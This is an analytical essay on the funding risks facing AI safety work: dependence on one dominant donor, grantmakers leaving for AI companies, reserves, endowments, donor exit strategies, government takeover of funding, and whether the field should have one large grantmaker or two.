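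Funding for policy work is most at risk, because politicians have more reason to attack a think tank that drafts bills than a laboratory that studies how neural networks work. But the same donors often support both. If Good Ventures stopped funding AI policy to avoid retaliation, technical researchers would keep their grants, but if it stopped funding AI work altogether, they would lose them over a dispute they had no part in. Conservative groups would be in a particularly difficult position, since some already can't count on Good Ventures and a public link to effective altruism could alienate their allies on the right.

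Donors do not always withdraw under pressure. Good Ventures became more open to conservative policy work in 2025, and many individual donors joined the election fight in 2026. Brockman's reversal shows that the industry's donors are also vulnerable to pressure.

### When grantmakers leave for AI companies

A field can keep its donors and still lose access to their money if the people who choose the grants leave. AI companies want employees who understand AI safety, and they can offer shares, which a charity cannot. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. Some moves do less damage because the person goes on to direct funding elsewhere. Jacob Trefethen, for example, left Coefficient Giving to lead the OpenAI Foundation's work in the life sciences.

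Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they direct the $1.8 billion forecast for 2026, each is responsible for an average of $30 million to $60 million. The *Bulletin*'s count of about 110 staff is higher, probably because it includes people who don't choose grants.

Coefficient Giving grants an average of more than $14 million a year per member of staff, so ten departures that each took six months to fill would delay roughly $70 million of grants. Colleagues could make up some of that by approving larger grants to groups they already know. Established organisations would then get their money on time, while newcomers, individuals and anyone asking for a small grant, such as $100,000, would lose out first, because a small grant can take almost as much checking as a large one.

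Losing trusted colleagues could also change a donor's mind. Tuna has said that her sense of urgency about AI came partly from trusting the colleagues closest to it. If they left and their successors were less convinced or less persuasive, Good Ventures might drift towards other causes. The MacArthur Foundation withdrew from nuclear arms control soon after the head of its nuclear programme left.

Campaign groups depend less on professional grantmakers, because their donors usually decide for themselves where to give. These groups would be more affected if an AI company hired their own leaders.

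### Whether the field is about to have too much money

Many people in the field would object that AI safety should be preparing for a surge in funding instead. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) predicted "vast torrents of money" for AI safety. It put spending on AI at 100 to 1,000 times spending on safety, and argued that even at a constant ratio, safety budgets would grow along with the industry. It also expected people to want a higher share for safety as they learned of the risks. Non-profits spend about $10 billion a year on climate change, more than five times what AI safety was expected to receive in 2026.

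On this view, the shortage is of people who can spend money well. Asterisk wrote that the money Ransohoff estimated could support 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and warned that it would arrive faster than anyone could absorb it. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held his team back, and that hiring was part of the problem. But when the team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

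This view seems right for 2026. Coefficient Giving has said that it lacks staff more than money, and its commitments have grown faster than forecast. Hazell's call for more grantmakers therefore addresses a real problem, and a talented researcher with a good plan is probably more likely to get funding now than at any time since FTX collapsed.

However, plenty of money now does not secure the field's future. When the Packard Foundation's grants shrank after the technology crash, the groups in most danger were those that had grown during the boom. A research group that uses new gifts to grow from 20 people to 60 has to raise three times as much every year to stay that size. If its donors then return to their earlier level of giving, it must lay off 40 people, even though nobody has lost interest in AI safety.

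## What grantees and donors can do in advance

A group that triples in size during a boom can limit the damage from a later loss of funding by preparing while money is still plentiful. Every protection has a drawback, usually that the group does less research now, and none works against every kind of loss.

### Reserves and longer grants

The simplest protection is a reserve. A group that spends $3 million a year needs $3 million in the bank to keep running for twelve months without new funding. If it saves 5% of its budget each year, it will take twenty years to get there. Young groups can therefore build a large reserve only if a donor pays for it, and donors are reluctant to, because the money funds no research while it sits in the bank. A visible reserve can also put off other donors, who conclude that the group does not need their money.

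Reserves work best against delays, such as a renewal that arrives four months late. If a donor leaves for good, a reserve gives the grantee time to find a replacement or shrink in an orderly way. The grantee can also lose part of the reserve if the donor it came from goes bankrupt and the estate claws the money back, so the finance director should record which donor each part came from.

Longer grants give grantees more warning when a donor changes its mind, because the money keeps coming until the term ends. If a three-year grant comes up for renewal only when it expires, a donor who changes course at a random moment leaves the grantee with 18 months of funding on average. If the donor instead adds a year to the grant every year, the grantee always has between two and three years left. This is much safer for the grantee, but it ties up more of the donor's money. A funder that gave $350 million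 a year on those terms, about what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025, would always have at least $700 million promised that it could not move to a better idea or an emergency.

Grantees generally also want the money to be unrestricted. Trialogue (2025), a South African consultancy that advises companies on social spending, argues that multi-year, unrestricted grants let non-profits cover core costs and respond to change. When a donor leaves, unrestricted grants also let a non-profit's directors choose which work to save, whereas with project grants that depends on when each grant expires. The donor gives up some control, and its last year of support may pay for work it never liked.

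### How far to diversify

The standard advice to charities is to have many sources of income. *Build a More Resilient Nonprofit with Revenue Diversification*, an accounting firm's guide, says that healthy non-profits generally get no more than 25% to 30% of their revenue from any one stream. The guide gives no evidence for this limit, and most groups in a field with a dominant donor could not stay under it.

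The reason is arithmetic. If every grantee keeps a donor's share of its income below a ceiling c, the donor's share of the whole field must also be below c. So if the other donors together give O, the most that the large donor can give is:

largest possible giving = O × c / (1 − c)

In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety, and the other listed funders gave $154 million. If no donor could provide more than 50% of the field's funding, Coefficient Giving could have given at most $154 million. With a 30% ceiling it could have given $66 million, and the field would have had $220 million instead of $505 million. A single group can sensibly set itself a ceiling, but a whole field that did so would turn away much of its money. The share lost would fall as other donors gave more. On the 2026 forecasts, a 50% ceiling would remove a little over $200 million out of about $1.8 billion.

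Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. This creates an implicit match, because each dollar that such a group raises elsewhere lets it accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

Matching gives new donors a good reason to start, since each dollar they give brings the group two. But if an outside donor who gives $500,000 leaves, a group at its ceiling loses that money and about $500,000 from Good Ventures as well. A match that ends after the new donor's first gift avoids this problem.

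Researchers have studied for decades whether diversifying revenue makes non-profits financially healthier. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined 40 of these studies in a 2019 meta-analysis and found that diversified groups did slightly better on average. In Nonprofit Quarterly, they describe the underlying findings as "messy and conflicting". Some studies measure revenue growth, others volatility, profit margins or survival, and diversification can help with one while harming another.

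Evidence on whether diversifying revenue protects nonprofits is mixed. Despard, Nafziger-Mayegun and colleagues (2017), in *Does revenue diversification predict financial vulnerability among non-governmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa?*, found that organisations with four or more types of revenue had an 87% lower probability of being financially vulnerable than those with one. Some of that difference may arise because well-run organisations find it easier to attract several kinds of funder. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services*, which followed 11,335 American organisations from 2003 to 2020, found that diversification harmed their finances.

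Hung and Hager explain how adding new kinds of income can harm a charity. Each kind needs its own staff, software and expertise, and some cost more than they bring in for the first few years. A government contract may not cover the full cost of the work, so the charity spends its scarce unrestricted money to make up the difference. Donors who see a large contract may decide that the charity no longer needs them, an effect economists call crowding out. Something similar could happen in AI safety if a rich new donor assumes that Coefficient Giving will pay for anything good.

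*How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Fine, 2007) is the most direct challenge to the standard advice. Foster and Fine identified 144 American non-profits, excluding hospitals and colleges, that were founded since 1970 and reached $50 million in annual revenue by 2003. Of the 110 with good financial data, about 90% relied on one dominant type of funding, such as government money or corporate gifts, which supplied just over 90% of their income on average. The American Kidney Fund, for instance, never raised more than $6 million a year while it relied on a mixture of sources. After a change in federal law, it concentrated on corporate donations to cover patients' dialysis costs, and it raised nearly $70 million in 2004.

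Later work found the same pattern. *Funding Strategies of Large US Nonprofits* (Kelley, Isom and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 90% of very large non-profits still raised most of their money from one category of funding, and that a growing share of them relied on philanthropy. About 30% also had a second category that supplied at least a tenth of their revenue, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Kelley, Senbet and colleagues (2025) report that most smaller non-profits also rely on one category.

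These studies looked at organisations that still existed. A charity that concentrated on one kind of funding and closed when that funding ended would not be among the 144, so the results show how successful groups grew but not how risky the strategy was.

The conflict with the usual advice is also smaller than it looks, because both sides mostly count types of income, while a grantee has to worry about how many payers it has. A think tank funded by ten foundations has one type of income, while one funded by a foundation, a government contract and a paid newsletter has three types but could still collapse if the foundation left. The leaders Foster and Fine interviewed cared a great deal about having several payers. Youth Villages, which helps troubled children, got more than 90% of its money from state governments, but from several departments in several states. Population Services International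 once received more than 90% of its $4 million income from the US Agency for International Development. By the time its income passed $200 million, it had added the British, German and Dutch governments and the United Nations.

An AI safety group may do better to look for more philanthropists before starting a consultancy or bidding for contracts, since its staff already know how to write grant proposals. Donors with AI shares may all cut back at the same time, so a smaller gift from a family that made its money in shipping may be worth more effort than a larger one from another donor with AI shares.

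### Endowments

An endowment is the strongest protection against any donor's departure, and the most expensive. A group that spends $3 million a year needs a $60 million endowment if it earns 5% a year after inflation. That is as much as Longview, the second-largest funder in the 2025 table, directed to the entire field that year. Endowing all of AI safety at its 2025 size would take about $10 billion.

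That money would also be spent very slowly. People who expect the most dangerous years of AI development to come soon have little need for an institution that lasts until 2080, so a fund designed to run out suits them better. At the same 5% return, about $23 million pays for $3 million a year for ten years.

The trustees of an endowed group answer to no donor, so a group that has become complacent or wrong can carry on for decades. Many of the endowments on offer in AI safety would also come as AI shares, which don't protect the group until it sells them. Professorships avoid some of these problems because a university employs the professor, as happened with the law professors that John M. Olin's foundation supported. The university also chooses the professor, who is free to choose what to study after tenure.

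### What a departing donor can do

A departing donor can help its grantees at little expense by giving them early notice, so they can start looking for money while they still have some. But the best staff may leave first, and other funders may take the donor's exit as a sign that the work is poor. The donor can reduce the second risk by saying publicly why it is leaving and which subjects it is dropping.

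Suppose a group has a budget of $3 million, gets $1.8 million (60%) from one donor and has a reserve of $1.5 million. Suppose also that new donors give nothing in the first year after the group learns that this donor is leaving, $600,000 in the second, $1.2 million in the third and the full $1.8 million from the fourth. The table compares three exits. In the taper, the donor pays 75%, 50% and then 25% of its usual grant.

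| Income ($m) | No notice | One more full year | Three-year taper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.55 |
| Year 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Year 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.85 |
| Year 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Shortfall over the first three years | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| After using the $1.5m reserve | 2.1 short | 0.3 short | 0.6 left |
| Cost to the departing donor | 0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

If the donor gives no notice, the reserve runs out after ten months, and in the second year the group can afford only 60% of its staff. It would then have to rebuild in the third and fourth years, probably with different people. With the taper, the group does not have to dismiss anyone. The taper costs the donor 18 months of its usual giving.

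The example depends heavily on new donors appearing, as they did for only some of MacArthur's nuclear grantees. If none do, the group ends at $1.2 million a year whichever exit the donor chooses, and the taper only spreads the decline over three years. In that case, the group should use those years to merge or to help its staff find jobs elsewhere.

Every dollar of final grants reduces the shortfall by a dollar, so paying the full $2.7 million matters more than how the donor divides it. Paying it all at the start is often better for the grantee, which can then plan its decline or recovery without depending on the donor's fortune. But the donor loses the chance to stop if the group misuses the money.

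A donor can also help to find its own successors, ideally years before leaving. It has information that a newcomer would need a long time to gather, such as reports on what each grantee achieved and opinions about which managers are competent. Coefficient Giving already does some of this for people who give at least $250,000 a year to AI safety, by building them quarterly or yearly lists of recommended grants and introducing them to other experts. This brings in money that could continue if Good Ventures stopped giving, but donors who rely on the lists would lose their adviser if Coefficient Giving closed.

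### Making the money safer

An adviser to large donors says many of them take too much risk with their investments and too little with their giving. They hold the money they intend to give away in a single company's shares, then give it only to the safest charities. When Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares in April 2026, they kept so many that buyers could not get as many as they wanted. Keeping the shares has paid off so far. But if AI shares crash, most of the field's other donors will be poorer too, and a donor who sold earlier will be one of the few able to help.

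Donors can protect their grantees without selling all their shares. Suppose a foundation has $300 million in one company and has promised grantees $30 million a year for three years. If it keeps all the shares and they fall 80%, it has $60 million left to meet $90 million of promises. If it first sells $90 million of shares and buys Treasury bills, it can pay every grant on time and still has $42 million in shares after the same fall. The cost is the gain it gives up, which would be $180 million if the shares tripled. That money could fund a lot of research, so some donors could reasonably refuse to sell. But selling enough to cover existing promises is easier to defend than selling everything, because grantees have already hired people in reliance on those promises.

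Donors' promises vary in how well they protect grantees. A pledge announced to a newspaper does not bind the donor. A signed pledge is sometimes enforceable in American courts, depending on the state and on whether the charity spent money in reliance on it, but few charities will sue a donor who might give again. Moving shares into a foundation or a donor-advised fund commits the money to charity, but not to any particular field. A signed grant agreement with dollar amounts and payment dates protects a particular grantee, and money paid in advance protects it better.

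Donors have a good reason to avoid long commitments. John D. Rockefeller 3rd could correct the Population Council in the 1970s because it still needed his money. If he had endowed it twenty years earlier, he could only have tried to persuade it. Buffett, who called his gifts to the Gates Foundation irrevocable and then stopped them, would probably agree. A workable compromise is for donors to commit firmly for two or three years at a time, list in the agreement the few things that would end it early, such as fraud, and say plainly that they hope to continue after that but are not promising to.

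### Handing a field to government

Governments can pay for a field longer than any donor can, and American foundations tried to hand area studies over to government. Area studies covers the languages, history, geography, politics and economics of one part of the world. The Rockefeller Foundation started with a conference in 1944 and spent more than $8 million on the subject between 1946 and 1954, beginning with Columbia University's Russian Institute, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The Ford Foundation then expanded the work, giving $35 million in fellowships over about 25 years, another $15 million in grants from 1960 and $21 million in 1961 to build programmes at universities such as Michigan, Yale and Princeton, according to Philanthropy Roundtable.

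The US government was already paying for some of it. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress passed an emergency education law whose Title VI covered up to half the cost of university language and area centres. The International Education Act of 1966 removed the 50% limit and authorised grants for graduate centres and undergraduate teaching in international studies. Johnson signed it on 29 October, but Congress never funded it.

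In the United States, a law of this kind only authorises spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. According to the National Academies' *International Education and Foreign Languages*, Congress did not do so because Johnson was preoccupied with the Vietnam War, members were tired of presidential initiatives and new spending, and universities had little political influence. Other programmes shrank at the same time. *The Crisis of International Education*, written while supporters were still waiting for the money, reported that Congress had cut international exchanges from $46 million to $31 million.

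Ford wound down its area studies programme around then. The usual explanation is that its officials expected the Act to replace their money, but Ford also had to reduce its spending. Its grants had exceeded its income by more than $1 billion over the years, and its new president, McGeorge Bundy, announced that annual grants would fall from $362 million to about $200 million, as Time reported. Ford would probably have cut area studies somewhat even if it had expected nothing from Congress, but the Act gave it a reason to think the cut would do little harm.

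Title VI, the original emergency programme, proved a better successor than the ambitious law meant to improve on it, but it was not secure either. The Nixon administration tried to abolish it, and universities saved it by lobbying, with help from Henry Kissinger. Its supporters still had to fight funding cuts under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, according to the National Academies. The government spent about $229 million on Title VI between 1958 and the late 1970s, according to GAO, the federal auditor.

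Most of the centres survived, probably because universities employed the professors and had students who wanted the courses. But the government had its own purposes in supporting the centres. Lockman's *Field Notes* describes how Bundy had urged scholars to serve state power more effectively, and how more and more of them came to doubt that this was wise as the war in Vietnam went wrong.

The arrangement lasted until September 2025, when the Department of Education cancelled all 228 current Title VI grants. It called the grantees' work "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities" but did not accuse any of them of failing, according to *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES* by Magdó (2026), who helps to run one of the affected centres. Universities had a week to ask for reconsideration, but the department told them in the same notice that it had already redistributed the money,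 according to NAICU, an association of private colleges. Eighty centres and programmes appealed, and the department turned them down with identical letters. About 1,900 students lost language fellowships worth more than $30 million. Congress restored the funding in January 2026, but by March the department was more than seven months behind in arranging a new competition.

Governments could take over some AI safety work. Control research, which Redwood pioneered with philanthropic money, now also takes place at the UK AI Security Institute, and public institutes have obvious reasons to want tests of whether an AI system could help someone build a weapon. Officials are much less likely to fund groups that criticise their policies, as biosecurity think tanks found after Sloan left, and they cannot easily fund advocates who campaign for new laws. Ministers can also change a public body's purpose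 more quickly than most foundations change theirs. Both the British and the American institutes, for example, dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

An institute that employs its own researchers also replaces only part of what a donor does. If Coefficient Giving left, a researcher at a non-profit might get a government job, but the non-profit would still close. To take over the funding, the institute would need a large budget for outside grants, and that budget would need to have survived at least one change of government. No country has yet shown that it has such a budget on the scale of Coefficient Giving's. Donors who mean to leave should therefore wait until legislators have provided the money, preferably more than once, and not rely on a signed law, as Ford's officials did if the usual account is right.

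### One large grantmaker or two

The remaining protection concerns how new money enters the field. The adviser who thinks donors have risk backwards would rather see two separate funders the size of today's Coefficient Giving in 2027 than one twice as large. He runs an advisory business and a small fund, and both would benefit if donors spread their money more widely.

Part of his case is that groups depend on a single funder, where one programme officer's judgement can decide whether they survive. People who work for one funder are also less likely to correct each other's mistakes than the same people would be in separate organisations. A single funder is also badly placed to handle every size of grant, because staff weighing a $100 million proposal will not give a fast answer to someone who urgently needs $100,000.

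He also doubts that the largest grantmakers could spend the coming money. Coefficient Giving gave more than $1 billion to all its causes last year, and GiveWell gave $418 million. If each doubled in a year, which he considers the limit for a large organisation, they would handle about $2.8 billion, less than a tenth of the $37 billion a year that Nan Ransohoff estimated. The rest would sit unspent. Coefficient Giving partly supports his view. It estimates that it can usually recommend to outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, because Good Ventures leaves some good opportunities unfunded. An independent second funder could start with those.

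Splitting Coefficient Giving's 2025 share between two equal funders would cut the field's concentration index from 0.51 to about 0.26 and raise the effective number of donors from 2.0 to 3.8.

One argument against a second Coefficient Giving is that experienced AI safety grantmakers are scarce, and it would hire many of them away from the first. The field would then have two organisations with the same opinions and half the experience each. New funders would also make worse grants for a few years, duplicate each other's vetting and sometimes unknowingly fund the same project. Defenders of a second funder reply that there are many capable people outside this small circle, including the 260,000 or so aid workers who recently lost their jobs. Few of those aid workers, however, could judge a proposal on how neural networks work.

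The more serious objection is the unilateralist's curse, which gets worse with every funder who can act alone. The usual remedy is for funders to share information and hold back when most of their peers disagree. A simple version requires a second funder to agree to any project that could do serious damage. In the table, each funder is assumed to have an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project and a 50% chance of recognising a good one.

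| Funders and rule | Harmful project funded | Good project funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 50% |
| Two, either can act alone | 19% | 75% |
| Five, any can act alone | 41% | 97% |
| Five, two must agree | 8% | 81% |
| Fifteen, any can act alone | 79% | over 99% |
| Fifteen, two must agree | 45% | over 99% |

Five funders who each need a second funder to agree do better than a single funder on both counts. In a group of fifteen, two are likely to be mistaken, so a larger group would need to require more agreement. The advantage would be smaller if the funders shared blind spots. Requiring agreement also delays decisions and gives the largest funder considerable informal power, since the others will want its agreement most.

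The unilateralist's curse is a good argument against having fifty independent funders but a weak one against adding a second large funder. A single dominant funder can also back a harmful project, and no other funder is in a position to dissuade it.

Having two funders instead of one would protect the field's judgement more than its income. The only fortunes likely to create a rival to Good Ventures soon are those of Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, and both consist mainly of AI shares. Research groups with two such funders would get a second opinion on their proposals, but a fall in AI shares could cut both grants in the same year.
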